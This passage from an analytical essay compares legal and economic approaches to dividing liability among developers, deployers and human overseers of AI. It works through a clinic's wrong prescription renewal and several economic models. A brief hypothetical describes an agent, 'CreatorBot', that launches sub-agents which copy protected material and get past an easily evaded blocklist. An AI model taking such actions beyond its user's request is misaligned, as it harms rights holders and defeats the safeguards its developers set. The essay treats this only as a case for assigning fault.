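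People can also trust a machine too little. In a third study, participants who had seen a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human adviser, even after seeing the model perform better. So an employer can't solve the problem just by telling staff to be suspicious.

From this research, Mayrhofer derives several precautions that a company could take:

- have employees write down their own opinion before they see the AI's;
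- give them advice from more than one AI system;
- train them to question both their own judgement and the machine's;
- tell them how well the system performs and why their task matters.

Mayrhofer uses the Hand formula to decide whether a precaution is also reasonable. A large company can afford more than a start-up. A second opinion is more useful when the human and the machine look at different things. If the clinic's pharmacist only rereads the record the system has just read, an independent check may prevent few mistakes.

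The victim still has to prove carelessness, which is hard for someone who has never seen how the company organises its work. Mayrhofer accepts this and argues that rules on disclosure and presumptions should also help victims of decisions made jointly by humans and AI.

A more awkward problem is that the same precaution can both help and harm. Experience with a system teaches employees where it fails, but it also makes them rely on it out of habit. Mayrhofer doesn't claim that the research resolves such conflicts, but the findings would at least give a court a better basis than intuition for deciding whether a company should have arranged the work differently.

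### A weighted graph of causes

Mukherjee and Chang doubted in their earlier paper that anyone could reliably separate the human's part from the machine's. Their *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way to trace fault through the machine to the people and companies behind it.

The Operational Agency Graph is a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI system. Arrows show who influenced whom, and labels describe how, for example through a design choice or an instruction. Each arrow is also weighted Heavy, Moderate or Light. Evidence about the AI system is used to judge the people and companies whose arrows lead to it.

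Three considerations determine the weight:

- Goal: did this person's act give the system a harmful objective or advance one? This stands in for intent.
- Foresight: was the harm predictable, for instance because the system's own logs had flagged it?
- Safety design: did the act fall below a reasonable standard of care, or exploit a weakness that did?

Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this with an imaginary agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is Heavy if documents show that the developer ranked speed above legal compliance, that its tests predicted the copying and that its blocklist was easy to get round. The user's arrow is Light if the request was innocent, but Heavy if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

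A court can check the evidence behind a weight, because the other side can demand the design documents and logs and question the experts. The weight itself is harder to check because no formula produces it, and Mukherjee and Chang leave the choice to the judge or jury. They suggest that a single internal email about a risk might justify Moderate, while a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons would justify Heavy. A court would also want to know whether two experts with the same evidence would choose the same weights.

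Turning the weights into money would add another arbitrary step. Suppose the clinic's graph has Heavy arrows for the developer and the clinic and a Light arrow for the pharmacist. If Heavy counts as 3 and Light as 1, the pharmacist's share is 1/7, or about $143,000. If Heavy counts as 5, the share is 1/11, or about $91,000. Mukherjee and Chang don't propose either conversion, though they allow a court to use numbers from 1 to 5 instead of words.

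Their analysis of an accident also shows that someone using the graph can still rely on hindsight. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang compare this with competitors' cars that stop after a collision, which is good evidence that a safer design was available. But they also rely on Cruise's later investigation and recall to show that the company should have foreseen the danger. The recall shows that the software was dangerous, but not that Cruise could have known this beforehand. American courts often exclude later safety improvements as proof of fault for similar reasons.

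One defence of the graph is that courts already set percentages of fault without a formula, often with little explanation. The graph would at least show the losing party which link the court considered important and why. It is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating a result.

### Strict liability whatever the stage

The simplest way to avoid arguments about oversight is to make one party pay whenever the system causes harm. The clinic's patient would have to prove only that the renewal was wrong and that the medicine caused the injury. Whether the pharmacist was on duty would matter only if the company that paid wanted to recover money from someone else. The Parliament's plan for high-risk systems and Britain's insurance scheme for self-driving cars both work roughly this way.

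Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents for which no court would have found them at fault. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither* cites this incentive as a reason for strict product liability, though a product liability claim still requires a defect.

Shrestha's own proposal could take courts much more work to apply than a simpler rule. Courts would first decide whether the AI was "automated", meaning that it follows its programming, or "autonomous", meaning that it acts on its own judgement and learns from its surroundings. If an autonomous system's own judgement had caused the harm, the court would then weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had influenced it more. Most modern systems do some of both, so each case could begin with expert witnesses arguing about which category applies.

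The best argument against strict liability is that it can discourage a safer system. Suppose a clinic without AI injures ten patients a year, four of them through carelessness, while an AI system would injure six. The clinic pays for four injuries under ordinary negligence law but would pay for all six under strict liability for AI, so it might keep the more dangerous arrangement to save money. Tschider discusses law professor Ryan Abbott's proposal to address this problem by judging AI that replaces a person under a negligence standard.

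One reply is that the old arrangement still caused four extra injuries, and it looked cheaper to the clinic only because the people who suffered its six blameless injuries bore the cost themselves. A legislator could also remove the more dangerous method's advantage by applying strict liability to the task, whether a person or a machine performs it. But that would be a much larger reform than a law on AI.

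### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and what followed

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 would have kept fault as the basis of claims and made it easier to prove, instead of imposing the strict liability that the Parliament had planned. A court could have ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and would have presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Under certain conditions, it would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

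In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

The draft's fifteenth recital suggested that it didn't cover harm from a human decision if the AI had only supplied information or advice, a limit that any successor should avoid. The Commission reasoned that the damage in such cases could be traced to a human act. As Mayrhofer points out, victims can usually show what the human did, but they can't easily show that it was careless and that more care would have prevented the damage. The clinic's patient might have lost the directive's help because a pharmacist had clicked "approve".

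The 2024 Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, but it does not cover claims against a deployer that used someone else's product carelessly. In a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini recommended a broader solution that would introduce strict liability for high-risk AI systems and make a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim's claim would then not require comparing degrees of control.

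Two US Senate bills from 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish specified information about the model. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers.

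The RISE Act has a reasonable aim, because professionals can judge a tool better if they know its limits. But it comes close to writing the liability shield Tschider describes into law. A radiologist can learn from a specification how often a system fails, but not which of today's scans it has misread. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, doesn't deal with this problem, because a developer can still blame the human.

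### Token reviewers and misleading labels

If liability depends on the oversight stage, someone has a reason to misdescribe that stage. A developer might add an "approve" button and call the system "supervised", knowing that the user will have two seconds to review each case. This would shift liability to the user without making anyone safer.

Such a reviewer can look convincing on paper, and even a diligent one may give little protection. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking a sample of a system's outputs may miss rare mistakes, and that people may react too slowly to prevent harm.

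The deployer may have the opposite incentive, to overstate the system's autonomy. Under the autonomy ladder, the clinic could argue that its system became more autonomous in October, so the developer should now pay more. The clinic would then benefit from having removed the pharmacist's check. Only Interface's insistence that users must deploy agents carefully prevents this.

Strict liability is the hardest rule to avoid by adding or removing a human reviewer, because the victim has to prove the same things either way. Companies could still dispute the definitions. The Parliament's plan covers systems that act "autonomously", and an operator might argue that a system doesn't if a human approves its actions. Companies could also use contracts to shift the final cost to each other, but the victim would already have the money.

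Among the rules that still consider oversight, Tschider's is the hardest to satisfy with nominal oversight, because the developer has to prove that the human could do the job. Developers may offer training certificates and a well-written manual as proof, so a court should ask instead for test results, such as how many planted mistakes reviewers caught at a normal working speed.

Under Mayrhofer's approach, a token reviewer counts against the company, because giving an employee forty files a minute is a careless way to organise a decision, but the victim has to discover this first. The Parliament's rule depends on actual control, so a label alone shouldn't change the result, and joint liability protects the victim while the companies argue. In Mukherjee and Chang's graph, a powerless reviewer can receive a Light weight, but each side will hire an expert to draw its own version. A company can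 also manipulate the answers to Yao's questions about whether an act was part of the job by writing the permissions broadly or narrowly.

The ladder is the easiest rule to exploit, because adding a cosmetic approval step could lower an agent's level. The ladder would be much safer if it counted an approval only when the reviewer had a real chance to refuse.

### Who would pay for the clinic's renewal

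The table shows how each rule would apply to the wrong renewal on 28 September and to the same renewal in October, when nobody could have stopped it. It assumes that the developer hosts and updates the system, the law classifies it as high-risk and autonomous in both months, and no contract between the companies changes the result.

| Rule | Renewal in September | Same renewal in October |
|---|---|---|
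| Autonomy ladder (Interface) | Mainly the clinic, as the user that could still intervene | More from the developer, although the clinic removed the check |
| Control (European Parliament) | The clinic and the developer each owe the patient $1,000,000, then divide it by control | The same, but the clinic's decision to remove the check could affect the division |
| Humans outside the loop (Tschider) | The developer, if the system was unsafe without supervision and the developer can't show that a pharmacist could catch its mistakes; the clinic for risks it accepted; the pharmacist only if reckless | The developer, if the system was unsafe without supervision; the clinic for risks it accepted |
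| Enterprise liability (Mayrhofer) | The clinic, if it failed to take a possible and reasonable precaution | Outside the proposal, because no human could reject the output; ordinary negligence law applies |
| Operational Agency Graph (Mukherjee and Chang) | Probably the developer and the clinic for most of it and the pharmacist for little; the court sets the amounts | The developer and the clinic, in amounts the court sets |
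| Strict liability | The company that the law names pays $1,000,000 and may recover some of it from others | The same |

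## What economic models say about the best division

A liability rule also affects how careful people are before anything goes wrong. Economists therefore ask which rule gives both the developer and the overseer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this standard to AI agents and warns that a party that never has to pay will invest too little in safety.

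### One loss and two precautions

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss in a given year, so the expected loss is $10,000. Two precautions would reduce it:

| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in probability | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer pays attention | $2,000 | 0.4 points | $4,000 |
| The developer tests the system | $3,000 | 0.5 points | $5,000 |

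Both precautions are worth their cost. Together they cost $5,000 and leave an expected loss of $1,000, for a total of $6,000. The total would be $8,000 with either one alone and $10,000 with neither.

Suppose the law makes each side pay a fixed share of the loss, whoever was careless. An overseer with a 30% share would not spend $2,000 on attention to save $1,200 in damages. The overseer needs a share of at least 2,000 ÷ 4,000 = 50% to justify spending on attention, and the developer needs at least 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60% to justify spending on testing. These shares add up to 110%, so no division of the loss gives both sides enough incentive to take care. With an equal split, only the overseer takes care. If the overseer bears 40% and the developer 60%, only the developer does.

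A negligence rule can lead both the developer and the overseer to take care, because each avoids liability by doing so. Suppose a careless party pays the whole loss if the other was careful, and two careless parties split it equally. If the developer tests, an inattentive overseer faces a 0.5% chance of paying $1,000,000, or $5,000 in expected damages, which is more than the $2,000 cost of staying attentive. If the overseer is attentive, a developer that skips the tests faces $6,000 in expected damages, which is more than the $3,000 cost of testing.

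Comparative fault works in much the same way, so the 50%, 40% and 10% in the clinic example are not fixed shares.

Even when both are careful, a 0.1% chance of the loss remains, for an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim bears it. The law could instead make the developer pay unless the overseer was careless. The developer's expected costs would then be $4,000 a year with testing and $6,000 without, so it would still test, and the overseer's incentive would not change. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) found that strict liability for the producer combined with fault-based liability for the user leads both to take the right amount of care, as does a rule that makes the physician alone fully liable.

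Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, also favour leaving the remaining loss with the manufacturer. They expect this to make safer robots cheaper and drive unsafe ones out of the market. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would first ask who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. The risk from an AI financial adviser can't be insured, because a market crash hits all its customers at once and no insurer can spread the loss.

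### When nobody is watching

Without an overseer, the probability of the loss is 1% if the developer doesn't test and 0.5% if it does. The developer must still bear at least 60% of the loss to have a reason to test, but the other 40% is no longer needed to keep an overseer vigilant. The developer can therefore bear the whole loss without making anyone less careful. The court also doesn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable, because a developer that pays for every accident has its own reason to work that out.

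The deployer still decides how much to use the system. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that people who pay for every accident consider both how carefully they do something dangerous and how often they do it. If the developer pays instead, the deployer may use the system too much.

Suppose a second department could use the tested system, gaining $4,000 a year and adding another $5,000 in expected losses. If the developer pays for accidents and charges a flat licence fee, the deployer will extend the system to that department, although the losses exceed the gain by $1,000. A developer that charged $5,000 for the extra risk would prevent this. Guerra and colleagues rely on a similar effect of liability on prices, but the developer can only charge this way if it knows how much each customer uses the system and for what.

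The deployer also chooses the oversight stage. Removing the overseer in the example saves $2,000 and adds $4,000 to the expected loss. If a rule like the autonomy ladder moved the whole loss to the developer at that point, the deployer would keep the saving. A court can prevent this by treating the deployer's removal of worthwhile oversight as careless. The deployer would then face $5,000 in expected damages for saving $2,000. The economic case for full developer liability is therefore strongest when human oversight would no longer prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

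### When users don't foresee their own inattention

So far the system's autonomy has been fixed. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, let the developer choose it. Their model has three steps:

1. A policymaker sets the user's share of any loss, α, and the developer pays the rest, 1 − α.
2. The developer, who has no competitors, chooses a price and the degree of autonomy, π. This is the proportion of situations the system can handle by itself.
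3. The user decides whether to buy the system, and deals with the situations it can't handle.

Each intervention costs the user an effort k and causes an expected harm H. More autonomy means fewer interventions, but it also makes the user less attentive, so H rises. With a development cost of c(π), the total cost to society if everyone uses the system is:

(1 − π)(k + H) + c(π)

The model assumes that the system never causes harm in the situations it handles itself, and that more autonomy reduces total expected harm even though users become less attentive. "Sophisticated" users know that their attention is limited, while "naive" users expect to make no mistakes.

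A little more autonomy saves users effort worth k, prevents expected harm B, and costs c′(π) to develop. Society should increase autonomy until k + B = c′(π). A developer that sells to everyone stops earlier, at k + (1 − α)B = c′(π), where α is the share of the loss it doesn't bear. It can charge users for the effort they save, but naive users won't pay to avoid harm they don't expect. The developer therefore provides too little autonomy unless it bears the whole loss.

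Full developer liability has a disadvantage, however, which Obidzinski and Oytana illustrate with a numerical example in which a quarter of users are naive:

| Autonomy | Chance that the user must intervene | Effort per intervention | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

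High autonomy is best for society, but a developer that pays for no harm earns more from low autonomy. (The paper gives profits of 11 and 7. Sophisticated users would pay only 14 for the low-autonomy system, not the assumed 16, which reduces the 11 to 9 but doesn't change the order.) If the developer pays for all harm, its options are:

| Autonomy | Price | Who buys | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
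| Low | 16 | Everyone | −1 |
| High | 32 | Everyone | 1 |
| High | 42 | Sophisticated users | 2 |
| Low | 26 | Sophisticated users | 5.5 |

Obidzinski and Oytana compare the first three rows and conclude that full liability can encourage autonomy but also give the developer a reason to exclude naive users. The last row, which follows from the same figures, shows a worse case of this problem. The developer would sell the less autonomous system to only three quarters of users, at a total cost to society of 44.5. With no developer liability, everyone would use that system and the cost would be 41.

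The conclusion changes again if users can choose how attentive to be and all know their limits. The best rule then places the whole loss on the user, because this encourages attention and the developer already takes the harm into account through the price. But liability has less effect on attention as the AI becomes more autonomous, because the user expects to intervene less often.

Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, worry about too much autonomy rather than too little, probably because the AI in their model can itself cause accidents. They find that setting liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it discourages research. For extreme risks, where full liability is impractical, they conclude that regulation can work better. Their assumption that the AI can cause accidents fits the clinic better than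 Obidzinski and Oytana's assumption, because the system issued the wrong renewal by itself.

### When users trust the system too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models systems that only give advice. Suppose an AI tells a doctor that a patient has cancer. The prediction is correct with probability q, but the doctor overestimates this probability as q̃. If the patient does have cancer, treatment would help with probability v, and the doctor can make an effort to find out whether it would help this patient. Treating a patient who doesn't have cancer causes a harm of c.

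In the model, the doctor goes ahead if the prediction favours treatment, unless the extra effort shows that it would be useless. Society benefits from more effort until:

(1 − q)(1 − v)c = cost of a little more effort

The doctor, who pays a share α of the harm, stops when:

α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c = cost of a little more effort

The two conditions are the same if the doctor pays for all the harm and judges the system correctly. The developer then also chooses the right accuracy, because the doctor will pay more for a system that reduces the risk of liability. In the two-precaution example, a deployer that owed the whole loss would be attentive and would pay up to $5,000 more for a tested system, so the developer would spend $3,000 on tests. Placing the whole loss on the user is therefore the best rule when there is no bias.

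This result can reverse when users overestimate the system. If the AI is right 90% of the time but the doctor believes it is right 95% of the time, the doctor expects half as many errors as the AI actually makes. Even a fully liable doctor will then take only as much care as if the harm were half as large.

Doctors' misjudgments of accuracy also distort how much the developer invests in it. If doctors believe that every system is 95% accurate, they won't pay for improvements and the developer will invest too little. If their confidence rises faster than the actual accuracy, they will overpay for improvements and the developer will invest too much.

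Moving some of the loss from the user to the developer reduces the total cost to society if:

A · q*′ · (q̃′ − 1) − E · [(q̃ − q) ÷ (1 − q)] · e*′ > 0

A and E are the harm that a little more accuracy and a little more effort would prevent. The terms q*′ and e*′ measure how much accuracy and effort rise when the user's share of the loss rises, and q̃′ is how fast perceived accuracy rises with actual accuracy. (The working paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its own explanation requires this direction.)

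The first part of the condition is the effect that sharing the loss has through accuracy. If users' confidence rises faster than the system's accuracy (q̃′ > 1), sharing the loss helps by reducing the developer's excessive investment in accuracy. If confidence rises more slowly, the effect is uncertain. Users check a more accurate system less, and a developer that shares the loss pays for some of the errors they miss. The developer may therefore prefer to make the system less accurate.

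The second part is the effect through the user's effort. Users have less reason to check when the loss is shared, but more when the system is less accurate. The fraction in square brackets shows why overconfidence matters most with very reliable systems. It is 0.5 for the doctor above, but 0.9 if the AI is right 99% of the time and the doctor believes it is right 99.9% of the time.

Automation bias is therefore a reason to consider sharing the loss, but it doesn't prove that sharing is better. Users may also trust a system too little, as radiologists did in research that Obidzinski and Oytana cite, and a fully liable user would then check too much.

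Could a negligence rule do better? In an earlier version, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, found that a minimum standard of quality for the developer generally achieves the best outcome, whereas full developer liability would end the user's effort. By 2025 they were more doubtful, for four reasons:

- courts may not know what accuracy to require;
- developers may not know what courts will require;
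- it can be expensive to find out how much a developer invested;
- a minimum standard can't stop a developer from investing too much.

### When buyers can't see how reliable the system is

Full user liability works in the model without bias only because users can see what they are paying for. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) assumes instead that users know the general state of the technology but not how much a developer has invested in its own system. If users pay for all harm, the developer gains nothing by improving the system, because users won't pay for an improvement they can't see. User liability can then be better only if it makes users check the output.

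One of their illustrations has these figures:

- a risky action brings the operator a gain of 4;
- there is a 30% chance that the action does harm, which costs third parties 20 and the operator's reputation 4;
- a check costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations.

An operator who bears full liability would check the AI's advice when the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, the advice isn't worth acting on, and above it, checking costs more than it saves.

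With the same figures, operator liability is better for society until the technology's baseline reliability reaches about 65%, and developer liability is better after that. Between 65% and 89%, a liable operator would still check, but the developer's improvements are worth more than the checks. The best rule may therefore shift liability from the operator to the developer as AI improves, but the change need not be gradual or in one direction. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) found in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* that as accuracy increases, the best level of liability sometimes rises before it falls.

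De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator has checked the output. Pure operator liability is better than this rule in fewer cases. But operators may then check too often, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer, and a court has to verify that they checked.

### What courts can observe and parties can pay

Negligence rules work in these models if courts can tell careful people from careless ones. In the two-precaution example, inattention costs the overseer $5,000 in expected damages only if the court always detects it. If the court detects it in fewer than 40% of accidents, expected damages fall below $2,000 and the overseer has no financial reason to pay attention.

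Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the ability to oversee a system doesn't show in its output, so a court can't tell from good results whether anybody was watching. Bauer considers whether a provider could instead prove its oversight by promising to pay more than the actual loss if something goes wrong, but it is uncertain how large a payment courts would enforce.

The best rule can also depend on the quality of the records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor. If the records separate the AI's mistakes from the natural course of the disease and from patients' failure to follow instructions, liability for the AI's mistakes can give the right incentives. If they don't, there may be no rule that can. Developers can also design the records their own liability will depend on, so it is risky to let them alone decide what to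 log.

The $2,000 cost of attention may also vary, because extra time on one case delays the others when staff are busy. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) therefore combines the choice of liability shares with a model of queues, which earlier work on contracts rarely did.

Liability also has less effect on people who can't pay the full damages. An inattentive overseer with $100,000 in savings faces expected damages of 0.5% × $100,000 = $500. They would need at least $400,000 in savings for a $2,000 precaution to be worthwhile. Making the developer cover the shortfall would compensate the victim, but it wouldn't give the overseer a reason to watch. Making the employer liable works better if it can afford the damages, because the employer controls the overseer's training and workload.

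### Has anyone tested the models?

The numbers in these papers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured whether developers test more, or overseers pay more attention, when the law changes their share of the loss. The closest evidence comes from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment in which 180 people made decisions with AI advice under different incentive schemes. The incentives significantly reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the combined performance of human and AI.

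This result supports the assumption that people check more when they have something to gain. But a reward in an experiment is immediate and certain, whereas a lawsuit is unlikely, may come years later, and may cost the overseer nothing if an employer or insurer pays. The experiment also has no developer choosing how much to invest, so it can't test the models' predictions about who should bear the larger share.
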